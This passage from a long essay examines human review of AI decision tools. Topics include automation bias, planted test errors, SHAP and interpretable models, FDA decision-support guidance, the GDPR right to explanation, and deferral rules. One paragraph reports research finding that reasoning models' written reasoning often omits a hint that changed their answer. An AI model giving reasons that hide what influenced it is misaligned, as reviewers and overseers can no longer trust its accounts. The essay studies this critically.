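The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or almost negligible. The figure also combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. A red light may have helped physicians reject errors, and a green one may have encouraged them to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted, but a gain on one kind of case could hide a loss on the other. Because the physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, we can't tell from the difference between the groups which part helped.

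The nudge also shifts some of the checking from the physician to three more AI models. These may be better at detecting errors that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer than errors ChatGPT makes itself, since different models can make the same mistakes. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the physician would have an extra reason to accept the wrong answer.

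### Changing how reviewers work

A deployer can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice, because the order seems to matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in 2021, along with other designs that make users think before they accept advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

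The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to form an opinion can handle only 48 of her 400 cases. She may catch more errors, but the tool no longer saves her much work. Deciding first also doesn't guarantee that she will notice a failing tool. In the experiment with the declining system, half of the participants judged each case before seeing the advice. Only three of those 24 mentioned the decline unprompted, the same number as in the other group. Those who judged first also became less confident in their first judgements as the system got worse, apparently because they were working with a bad tool, since their unassisted performance did not decline.

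Having reviewers decide before they see the advice also gives the deployer a record of their first and final judgements. If the deployer later learns the right answers, it can count how often the advice corrected reviewers and how often it misled them.

Planted test cases let a deployer measure how well reviewers catch errors without waiting for outcomes. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose a reviewer sees 400 cases a day, the tool gets four of them wrong, and the deployer adds eight cases with deliberately wrong recommendations. She now sees 12 errors a day, about 3% of her cases, which gives her more reason to stay alert. After 20 working days she has seen 160 planted errors. If she caught 96 of them, the deployer can estimate her detection rate at 60%, give or take about eight percentage points. The deployer could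 not calculate this from the tool's own 80 errors in that period, because nobody knows which cases they are.

If the planted errors are cruder than the tool's real mistakes, the deployer will overestimate its reviewers, and staff may learn to recognise the fakes. Someone has to write the cases and make sure that none of them leads to a real refusal or prescription. The deployer also needs test cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

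Lower caseloads give reviewers time to check, but the staff costs can be very high. Spending ten minutes on each of the 400 cases would take about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight full-time reviewers could cover. Extra time may not be enough. Without the countdown, the pathologists' errors were less severe, but they abandoned correct judgements just as often. A ten-second countdown is very different from a long queue of cases, though, so the study doesn't show what effect a smaller queue would have.

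A second reader adds staff costs. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors and work independently, together they catch 75%. But if both see the same persuasive recommendation, they may miss the same errors, and a second reader who knows that a colleague has already approved a case may check it less carefully. She is more useful if she sees neither the tool's advice nor her colleague's decision, but then she has to do the whole job again.

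The hours spent on a second reviewer might do more good elsewhere. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. The number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no higher. The trial compared two whole procedures, so it can't show whether a second reader catches an AI's mistakes, but it is a good reason not to assume that two people are safer than one person with an AI tool.

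Accountability can encourage or discourage careful review, depending on which decisions people have to defend. In the Polish job centres where managers discouraged overrides, agreeing with the tool was the safe choice. In Allegheny County, a child-welfare worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label but not to accept it. One alternative is to ask for reasons whether staff accept or reject the advice. Sánchez supports a recommendation that clinicians should be able to justify either choice without simply pointing to the system's output, and should record their reasons. However, even a one-minute note for each of 400 cases a day would take six hours and 40 minutes, and busy staff would soon start pasting in a stock sentence.

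### When more suspicion makes decisions worse

Most of these measures could improve decisions either by helping a reviewer tell good advice from bad or by making her more suspicious of all advice. Suspicion reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, the rejection of advice that is right. The joint-accuracy formula from the previous section implies that suspicion can lower overall accuracy when the tool is rarely wrong.

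Suppose a reviewer accepts 75% of wrong recommendations and rejects 0.5% of right ones. After a stern warning about AI errors, she accepts only 25% of the wrong recommendations but rejects 3% of the right ones. As in the formula, each decision has only two options. The table shows the results for 400 cases, first with four wrong recommendations and then with 200.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total wrong decisions |
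|---|---|---|---|
| 4 errors, before the warning | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 errors, after the warning | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 200 errors, before the warning | 150 | 1 | 151 |
| 200 errors, after the warning | 50 | 6 | 56 |

The warning cuts mistakes by almost two thirds when half the advice is wrong, but more than doubles them when 1% is wrong. Even then, the warning could be worth giving if the tool's rare errors are missed cancers and a needless override only means one more scan. But a deployer that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch would consider the warning a success in both cases.

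Reviewers can rely on AI too much or too little. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them on average. In a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, which the paper cites as a contrast, participants relied on correct advice more than on incorrect advice but relied little on AI overall. A warning about over-reliance might help the first group, but it probably wouldn't help the dermatologists and might make them less likely to use correct advice.

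Trust can also drop too far after a visible mistake. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. It also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Planted test cases can have the same effect, because a reviewer who mistakes a planted error for one of the tool's own may start rejecting sound advice. The deployer should therefore tell her soon afterwards which cases were tests.

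### From vignettes to practice

The two trials by Qazi and colleagues resemble the last two rows of the table more than the first two, because half of the recommendations in the flawed sets were wrong. A trial with a 1% error rate would need hundreds of cases to produce a few errors, so using a high rate is a sensible way to study how doctors respond to them. But a countermeasure that raises scores under these conditions could lower them in a clinic where the tool is nearly always right. To predict its effect there, researchers would need separate results for sound and flawed advice, which they could then weight by the clinic's error rate.

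Six cases in 75 minutes also cannot reproduce how months with a reliable tool affect someone's attention, so vignette studies may underestimate automation bias. They may also overestimate it, because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and has more to lose from a mistake. Written cases leave out part of the skill too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that a higher level of training protected strongly against automation bias, but the residents read descriptions of scans and did not interpret images.

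Evidence from practice is more reassuring, though it doesn't directly test how physicians respond to wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which patients had used it and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and concluded that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's output. But the researchers did not plant errors in that output. If the chatbot was usually right, physicians could have accepted a few serious errors without any visible change in the notes as a whole.

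The MASAI results have a similar limit. They show that radiologists using AI can find more cancers overall, even if automation bias makes them miss some they would have found alone. Neither trial measured how often doctors accept wrong advice in ordinary work. To measure this, a hospital would have to independently review a random sample of accepted recommendations, or plant errors in live work and withdraw them before they reached a patient.

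## Explaining recommendations

A loan officer whose screen shows only "refuse" can either accept the advice or assess the whole application herself. If the screen also gives reasons, she may spot a mistake faster. An explanation could also help an auditor looking for a fault across thousands of cases, or an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

Developers can make advice understandable from the start by using an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Or they can use a model that nobody can follow, often called a black box, and add a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate account produced after the output. Even a simple model is a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret.

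### A score the reviewer can work out herself

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within 30 days of going home. An interpretable model for this could be a short list of points:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more hospital stays in the past year | 3 |
| Ten or more regular medicines | 1 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Lives alone | 1 |

A total of 0 or 1 means a 5% chance of returning, 2 or 3 means 10%, and 4 or more means 25%. A 60-year-old with two recent stays and six medicines, who lives alone according to his record, has 4 points and a predicted risk of 25%. If the nurse knows that his daughter moved in last week, she can subtract a point, and the prediction falls to 10%.

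The list also shows her what the score leaves out. The score does not reflect whether the patient understood his instructions, so if he seemed confused, she can treat that as new information. The radiologists who double-counted evidence in the study by Agarwal and colleagues had no such list, and could not easily tell whether the AI's prediction already reflected a shadow they had noticed.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

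*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method of post-hoc explanation. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs using a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline case, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order of switching.

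For an input i, the Shapley value is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

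Suppose a lender's model predicts the percentage chance that an applicant will default:

f = 10 + 20A + 10B + 10AB

A is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and B is 1 if she recently changed jobs. Otherwise each is 0. The last term means that the two facts together raise the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. The prediction is 50% for an applicant with both, compared with a baseline of 10% for an applicant with neither.

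| Order of switching | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| B, then A | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The missed payment receives 25 points and the job change 15, which together account for the 40-point gap between this applicant and the baseline.

These numbers depend on the baseline. If the lender compared her with a customer who had missed a payment but kept the same job, A would receive 0 and B would receive 20, even though the model, the applicant and the prediction would be the same. Developers usually average over a sample of past cases, but they still have to choose the sample. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so for models with many inputs the software has to estimate the values or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

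A loan officer could easily read too much into the 25 points. If the applicant had not missed a payment, the model's prediction would have been 30 points lower, at 20% instead of 50%. Even that 30-point difference is only a fact about the model. For example, people who change jobs may default more often for some reason other than the change itself, so staying in a job might not make anyone more likely to repay.

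SHAP also does not check whether the data are correct. If the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, A would still receive 25 points. The values do not show whether the model suits the case, either. If the lender trained it on salaried employees, SHAP will still divide up the 50% for a freelancer who changes clients every month. Even a perfect division of the American health-care tool's predictions would not have shown a doctor that cost was the wrong target.

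### The case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. Much of the argument concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

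She argues that a simpler model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. A three-rule model that used only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

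Simple models also make some mistakes less likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. If errors in 130 entries are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 2% for a model with two entries, although one wrong entry in 130 will usually change the score less. She adds that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know this. They could see the omission if the formula were visible.

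Rudin argues that courts buy complicated models, even though simple ones perform well, because companies can charge for each prediction from a secret model, while nobody has found a good way to make money from three short rules. This plausibly explains the market for COMPAS, but it doesn't establish that simple models would do as well everywhere. Her evidence for that comes largely from her own projects and from studies of rearrest.

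Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. A lender that decides a million applications with a model one percentage point less accurate makes 10,000 more mistakes. Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long prescribed drugs without understanding why they work, because trials showed that patients benefited. On this view, a hospital should prefer a black box that performs well in a good trial to a readable model that performs worse. But a trial covers only certain patients and conditions, and a readable model may make it easier to notice when a new hospital's patients are different.

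Rudin's approach is harder to apply to images and text. A nurse can understand a points score because it uses facts such as "lives alone", but a radiologist can't interpret a single pixel in a scan. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She thinks developers can still build some of it in, for instance by making a model compare a new case with known examples. A doctor can look at those examples but may still be unable to follow how the model judged them similar to the new case.

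The case for interpretable models is strongest in decisions on credit, bail and benefits, because much of the data behind them already comes in tables. When the evidence is in case notes, a developer could use a language model only to extract facts, then feed those facts into a points-based score. The reviewer could check each extracted fact against the notes, but she would have to read all the notes to find any facts the language model missed.

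### How an explanation can misdescribe a model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. Post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful because they simplify the model. Rudin argues that they "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be a model that people could understand, making the original unnecessary.

Some methods explain a black box by building a simpler model that imitates it. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, then in the other 10% the simpler model explains an output the black box did not give, and a reviewer may not know which cases those are. The reviewer therefore cannot use the explanation to decide whether the black box is right in a particular case. Testing might still provide good evidence that the black box is accurate, so Rudin goes too far in concluding that a reviewer who cannot trust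 the explanation cannot trust the black box either.

An imitation that always gives the same output as the tool can still use different inputs. Suppose a tool predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone and explain that a defendant is high-risk because he is Black. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it analysed COMPAS. ProPublica's simple model of the scores depended on race, but COMPAS itself may have depended on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Slack and colleagues also showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer could hide a model's reliance on race from both of those methods, so a reassuring explanation from the provider doesn't rule out discrimination.

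Other explanations are too vague to check. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, but doesn't show how the model used them. Rudin gives an example in which the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A doctor who sees a bright patch over a lung may assume that the model detected the signs of pneumonia she would look for there, but the map shows only that this area influenced the output.

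Language models can produce fluent written reasons that omit what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a hint inserted into a question had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. A deployer would have to measure those rates, because the written reasons look equally convincing whether or not they leave out an influence.

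How much faithfulness matters depends on who is using the explanation. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know what actually drove the output, while a benefits officer mainly needs to know whether the claimant qualifies. If a chatbot quotes the rule that settles the case and the officer can look it up, the quotation is useful even if the chatbot reached its answer some other way.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

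Experiments have had discouraging results for both kinds of explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested interpretable models with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone received advice from a simple linear model with either two or eight inputs. Some could see how the model calculated the price, while others saw only the inputs and the result.

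Participants who saw a transparent model with two inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but they were no more likely to follow them. People who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect information overload. Someone busy following the arithmetic may not consider whether the apartment being assessed is unusual.

This result counts against the claim that interpretable models make human review safer, but it doesn't refute Rudin's wider case. The participants judged apartments one at a time and could not repair the model. Developers and auditors can use a readable formula to find faults before anyone relies on the model, as Rudin's team did with the grid data.

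Bansal, Wu and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) tested whether post-hoc explanations helped people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations brought no further gain. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In the joint-accuracy formula, this lowered both f, because they rejected good advice less often, and c, because they corrected mistakes less often.

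In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that might treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

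| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 |
| Ordinary AI with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to biased advice. The confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have helped modestly, but they clearly didn't make up the whole loss.

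Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which seems to make the answers more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate.

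### When checking is cheaper than solving

Many of these results could be accounted for by the hypothesis that an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task herself. Otherwise, the explanation may just give her more to read and another reason to agree with the recommendation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 participants across five studies. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which sometimes named the wrong exit. In some conditions the explanation marked a path through the maze. Checking whether a marked path runs into a wall is quicker than solving a large maze. The explanation reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard and the explanation was easy to check. This benefit shrank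 when the researchers made the explanation harder to use. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for being right.

The other experiments mostly fit:

| Experiment | Explanation | Easier to check than the task? | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | Marked path | Yes | People accepted less of it |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | Often | People accepted less of it |
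| Kim and colleagues | Supporting details without sources | No | People accepted more of it |
| Bansal and colleagues | Highlighted words or written reasons | Hardly | People accepted more of it |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's calculation | No | People corrected large errors less |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap | Partly | No clear change |

This table is weaker evidence than it looks, because knowing that an explanation didn't work makes it easy to judge that it was hard to check. Only the maze studies deliberately varied how hard the explanations were to check. The heatmaps are the most troublesome case, because a highlighted patch in an irrelevant part of an X-ray should quickly warn clinicians that something is wrong, yet they mostly failed to use it. They may not have known that an AI could be biased in this way. If so, reviewers need to know what a bad explanation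 looks like, even when explanations are easy to check.

The hypothesis also helps explain the workload problem. The reviewer with 400 cases a day had time for only 48 ten-minute checks. If the tool showed her the sentence in the file and the rule that settled each case, a check might take one minute, and she could check all 400 in six hours and 40 minutes. A general summary of the factors that influenced the model would not shorten the checks.

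For many important decisions, an explanation can't give people a quick way to check the recommendation. A doctor can verify that a patient's record contains a high potassium reading, but no short check will establish that the patient has six months to live. A benefits officer can confirm that a quoted rule exists and still miss an exception three pages later. Explanations also offer little protection when a tool fails to flag something, because there is no recommendation to explain.

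### What the FDA means by independent review

A 2016 US law exempts decision-support software from medical device regulation only if its advice can be checked. This is one of four criteria the software must meet, which the FDA sets out in its January 2026 guidance.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a device such as a heart monitor.
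2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

An AI tool that analyzes X-rays is therefore a device, however clear its explanations are. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device too. The exemption matters most for tools that work from a patient's records.

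For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, identify the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. A doctor should be able to tell whether the patients in the data resemble her own. The display should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary, though a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

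Two of the agency's examples of acceptable tools differ greatly in how easy they are to check. One lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines and shows which of the patient's details match each guideline, so a doctor could check it quickly. The other ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies, identifies the closest studies and provides the full reports. A doctor would have everything she needed to check the ranking, but doing it properly could take all afternoon.

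In the FDA's reading, tools that make a single recommendation fail the third criterion and are therefore devices. The agency refrains from enforcement where only one option is clinically appropriate, but the tools remain devices. This leniency covers, for example, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors could well disagree about whether only one antibiotic is appropriate, and a tool that shows one drug won't alert them to the question. At a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the same leniency covers a single risk score where such a score is clinically appropriate.

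The agency does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions meets the fourth criterion, because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis". Software that raises an alarm about sepsis or a stroke is therefore a device, as is a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. A tool that predicts long-term risk from a few routine facts may not face enforcement. The boundary is vague, because according to the FDA official, not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the criterion.

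This strictness is due to automation bias. The FDA describes errors of commission and omission, and it also considers how automated the software is. It holds that the bias gets worse in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper, but the experiments with pathologists and with planted ChatGPT errors suggest that having more time doesn't guarantee careful review.

### Whether reviewability on paper is enough

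There are good reasons to exempt some software. A program that warns of a known interaction between two drugs, and links to the official label, does little more than a reference book. Requiring the FDA's clearance for every such program would be expensive and could keep useful warnings from doctors. The fourth criterion also gives developers a reason to disclose their inputs, data and test results, which many buyers would otherwise struggle to get.

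The criterion concerns whether a doctor could review the advice, but the experiments suggest that this is a poor guide to whether she will catch its errors. According to the guidance, developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but at the town hall the FDA had no specific recommendations about what kind of testing would be enough. The official also said that software using a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables review. For such software, it would be especially useful to know whether doctors can tell a sound explanation from one that is fluent but wrong.

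A transcript of the guidance in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) includes the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it fails the fourth criterion because they do not adequately disclose its inputs, the details of its data or the main variables behind each suggestion. If they added that information, the tool could apparently qualify without any change to the algorithm. Doctors would be better informed, but this would not show that they caught more of the tool's mistakes.

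Exempting a tool because doctors can review its advice seems reasonable when they can check it against an independent source in a minute or two, as with the drug label or the kidney guidelines. Reviewability is a poor reason for exemption when a doctor would have to read a stack of studies or judge a statistical model from a description of its training data. The agency could ask developers of these harder-to-check tools for a test with planted errors. If 20 doctors each reviewed a set of cases with five wrong recommendations, and together they made only 30 of a possible 100 catches, the agency would have strong reason to doubt that they were reviewing the advice independently, whatever the tool's label disclosed.

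### The right to an explanation in EU law

The person a decision affects can sometimes check it better than the reviewer can. An applicant knows whether she missed a payment and can answer in seconds if someone tells her the decision depended on it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little about how it had calculated her score and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted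 the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

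The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind a decision worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

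The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, and the applicant's is 50%. Without the missed payment, her risk would have been 20% and the lender would have accepted her. Removing only the job change would have left it at 30%, and the lender would still have refused. She can tell from this that the missed payment is the fact worth disputing, which she could not have learned from the SHAP values of 25 and 15.

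A company cannot refuse to explain simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The authority can therefore compare the company's account with the actual calculation, which most applicants couldn't do even if they had the formula. The Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when it would reveal a trade secret.

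The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply to a deployer whose staff genuinely review each case. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for some decisions that people make using high-risk systems.

Enforcing these rights can take years, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not given the customer enough information. The Court of Justice answered the questions about enforcement in February 2025, more than five years later, and returned the case to Austria.

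Explanations also help individuals detect wrong data much more than a badly chosen target. The patients whom the American care programme passed over could each have confirmed that their insurance claims were accurate, but they could not have seen that equally ill White patients received higher scores.

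## When a tool should withhold its advice

A tool can hand some cases to a human reviewer without a recommendation, which is called deferral, and advise on the rest or settle them itself. Suppose a reviewer gets 400 cases a day and has time to check 48 properly. The tool would get four of the 400 wrong, including three of the 48 it is least sure of. If it defers those 48, she will check three of the cases it would get wrong every day, whereas 48 cases picked at random would include about one every two days. She also won't have a wrong recommendation to follow on the deferred cases.

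Having a tool withhold its advice when it is uncertain, and leave those cases to a human reviewer, works only if the tool's uncertainty predicts its errors well and the reviewer is more accurate than the tool on the cases she receives.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed when such a machine should decline to answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let an error cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and a referral to a person cost d. If the tool's most likely answer has probability p, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referral is cheaper when d is less than 1 − p, so the tool should refer a case if:

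p < 1 − d

If an error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of d = 0.1, the tool should refer every case in which its best answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. For example, if the tool estimates that a borrower has a 93% chance of repaying, approving the loan has an expected loss of 0.07, which is less than 0.1, so the tool should recommend approval. At 80%, the expected loss rises to 0.20, and a loan officer should decide.

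The penalty d for referring a case has to include the reviewer's mistakes as well as her time. If she gets 8% of the referred cases wrong, and her time on each case counts as 2% of an error, d is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1.

The rule changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 20 for missing a cancer, 1 for recalling a healthy woman and still 0.1 for a referral. If a woman's probability of cancer is p, the expected penalty is 20p for clearing her and 1 − p for recalling her. Referral has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 0.5% and 90%, so a tool that is 99% sure a woman is healthy should still refer her.

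Chow's rule also assumes that the tool is well calibrated. Suppose a tool assigns its best answer a probability of 95% in each of 1,000 cases but is right in only 80% of them. If a referral counts as a tenth of an error (d = 0.1), the tool answers all 1,000 cases and makes 200 errors, for a loss of 200, when referring them would have given a loss of 100. Underconfidence also increases the loss. A tool that assigns a probability of 85% but is right 97% of the time would refer all 1,000 cases, for a loss of 100, when answering them would have given a loss of only 30. The tool needs to be well calibrated near the threshold, not just on average, because the decision to refer depends on the probabilities there.

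### Deferring to a particular reviewer

Chow's rule uses the same d for every case, but a reviewer may be excellent at some kinds of case and poor at others. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), trains a tool on the reviewer's past decisions as well as on the right answers. If her time costs nothing, the tool should defer a case x when:

P(reviewer is right | x) > P(tool's best answer is right | x)

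A tool should hand a case to the human reviewer when she is more likely to be right. A tool with 95% confidence in its answer should therefore hand over the case if she gets 99% of such cases right, while one with 60% confidence should handle the case itself if she gets half of such cases wrong.

The system has one part that predicts the answer and another that decides whether to keep a case or defer it to a reviewer. Training penalizes the system for the tool's errors on the cases it keeps and for the reviewer's errors on the cases it defers. Developers often train both parts together, so the predicting part can specialize in the cases the system will keep. Its predictions on deferred cases may then be poor, so a deployer that later runs short of reviewers can't safely turn deferral off.

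A change of staff can also undo the benefit. Suppose half of a hospital's scans are of children and half are of adults, and the tool is right 85% of the time on both. The current radiologist is right on 95% of the children's scans and 75% of the adults'. The tool learns to defer the children's scans to her and assess the adults' itself, which gives 90% accuracy overall. If her replacement has the opposite strengths, the tool will still send him the children's scans, and overall accuracy will fall to 80%, below the 85% the tool would achieve alone.

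To retrain the tool for a new radiologist, the hospital would need that radiologist's decisions on cases with known answers. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adapts to an unfamiliar expert from a small sample of such decisions. Such a system would help a hospital with rotating staff, though a small sample may contain few of the rare cases on which doctors differ most.

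CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented in 2023, applies a simpler version of this idea to diagnostic AI that a hospital already has. It learns from past cases with an AI score, a clinician's opinion and a later confirmed diagnosis, and finds the ranges of scores in which clinicians were more accurate. It doesn't use the scan itself. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, while missing the same share of cancers and reducing clinicians' work by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it cut false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems.

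These results come from simulations based on old records. The clinicians had given their opinions during routine work, without knowing that an AI would have declined the case. Knowing this can change how people decide. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues had people classify wildlife photographs that an AI had left to them. Participants were more accurate when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. A hospital that shows radiologists the AI's uncertain score along with the referred scan may therefore lose part of the benefit.

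### A shortlist with a known error rate

A tool can also give a shortlist instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), makes the list long enough to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases that the developers did not use for training, all with known diagnoses, and will accept that 10% of the tool's lists omit the true diagnosis.

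1. For each of the 99 cases, it subtracts the probability that the tool gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the tool thought the truth unlikely.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, the 90th smallest.
3. For a new patient, it calculates the same score for every possible diagnosis and lists those that score no higher than the 90th.

With n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

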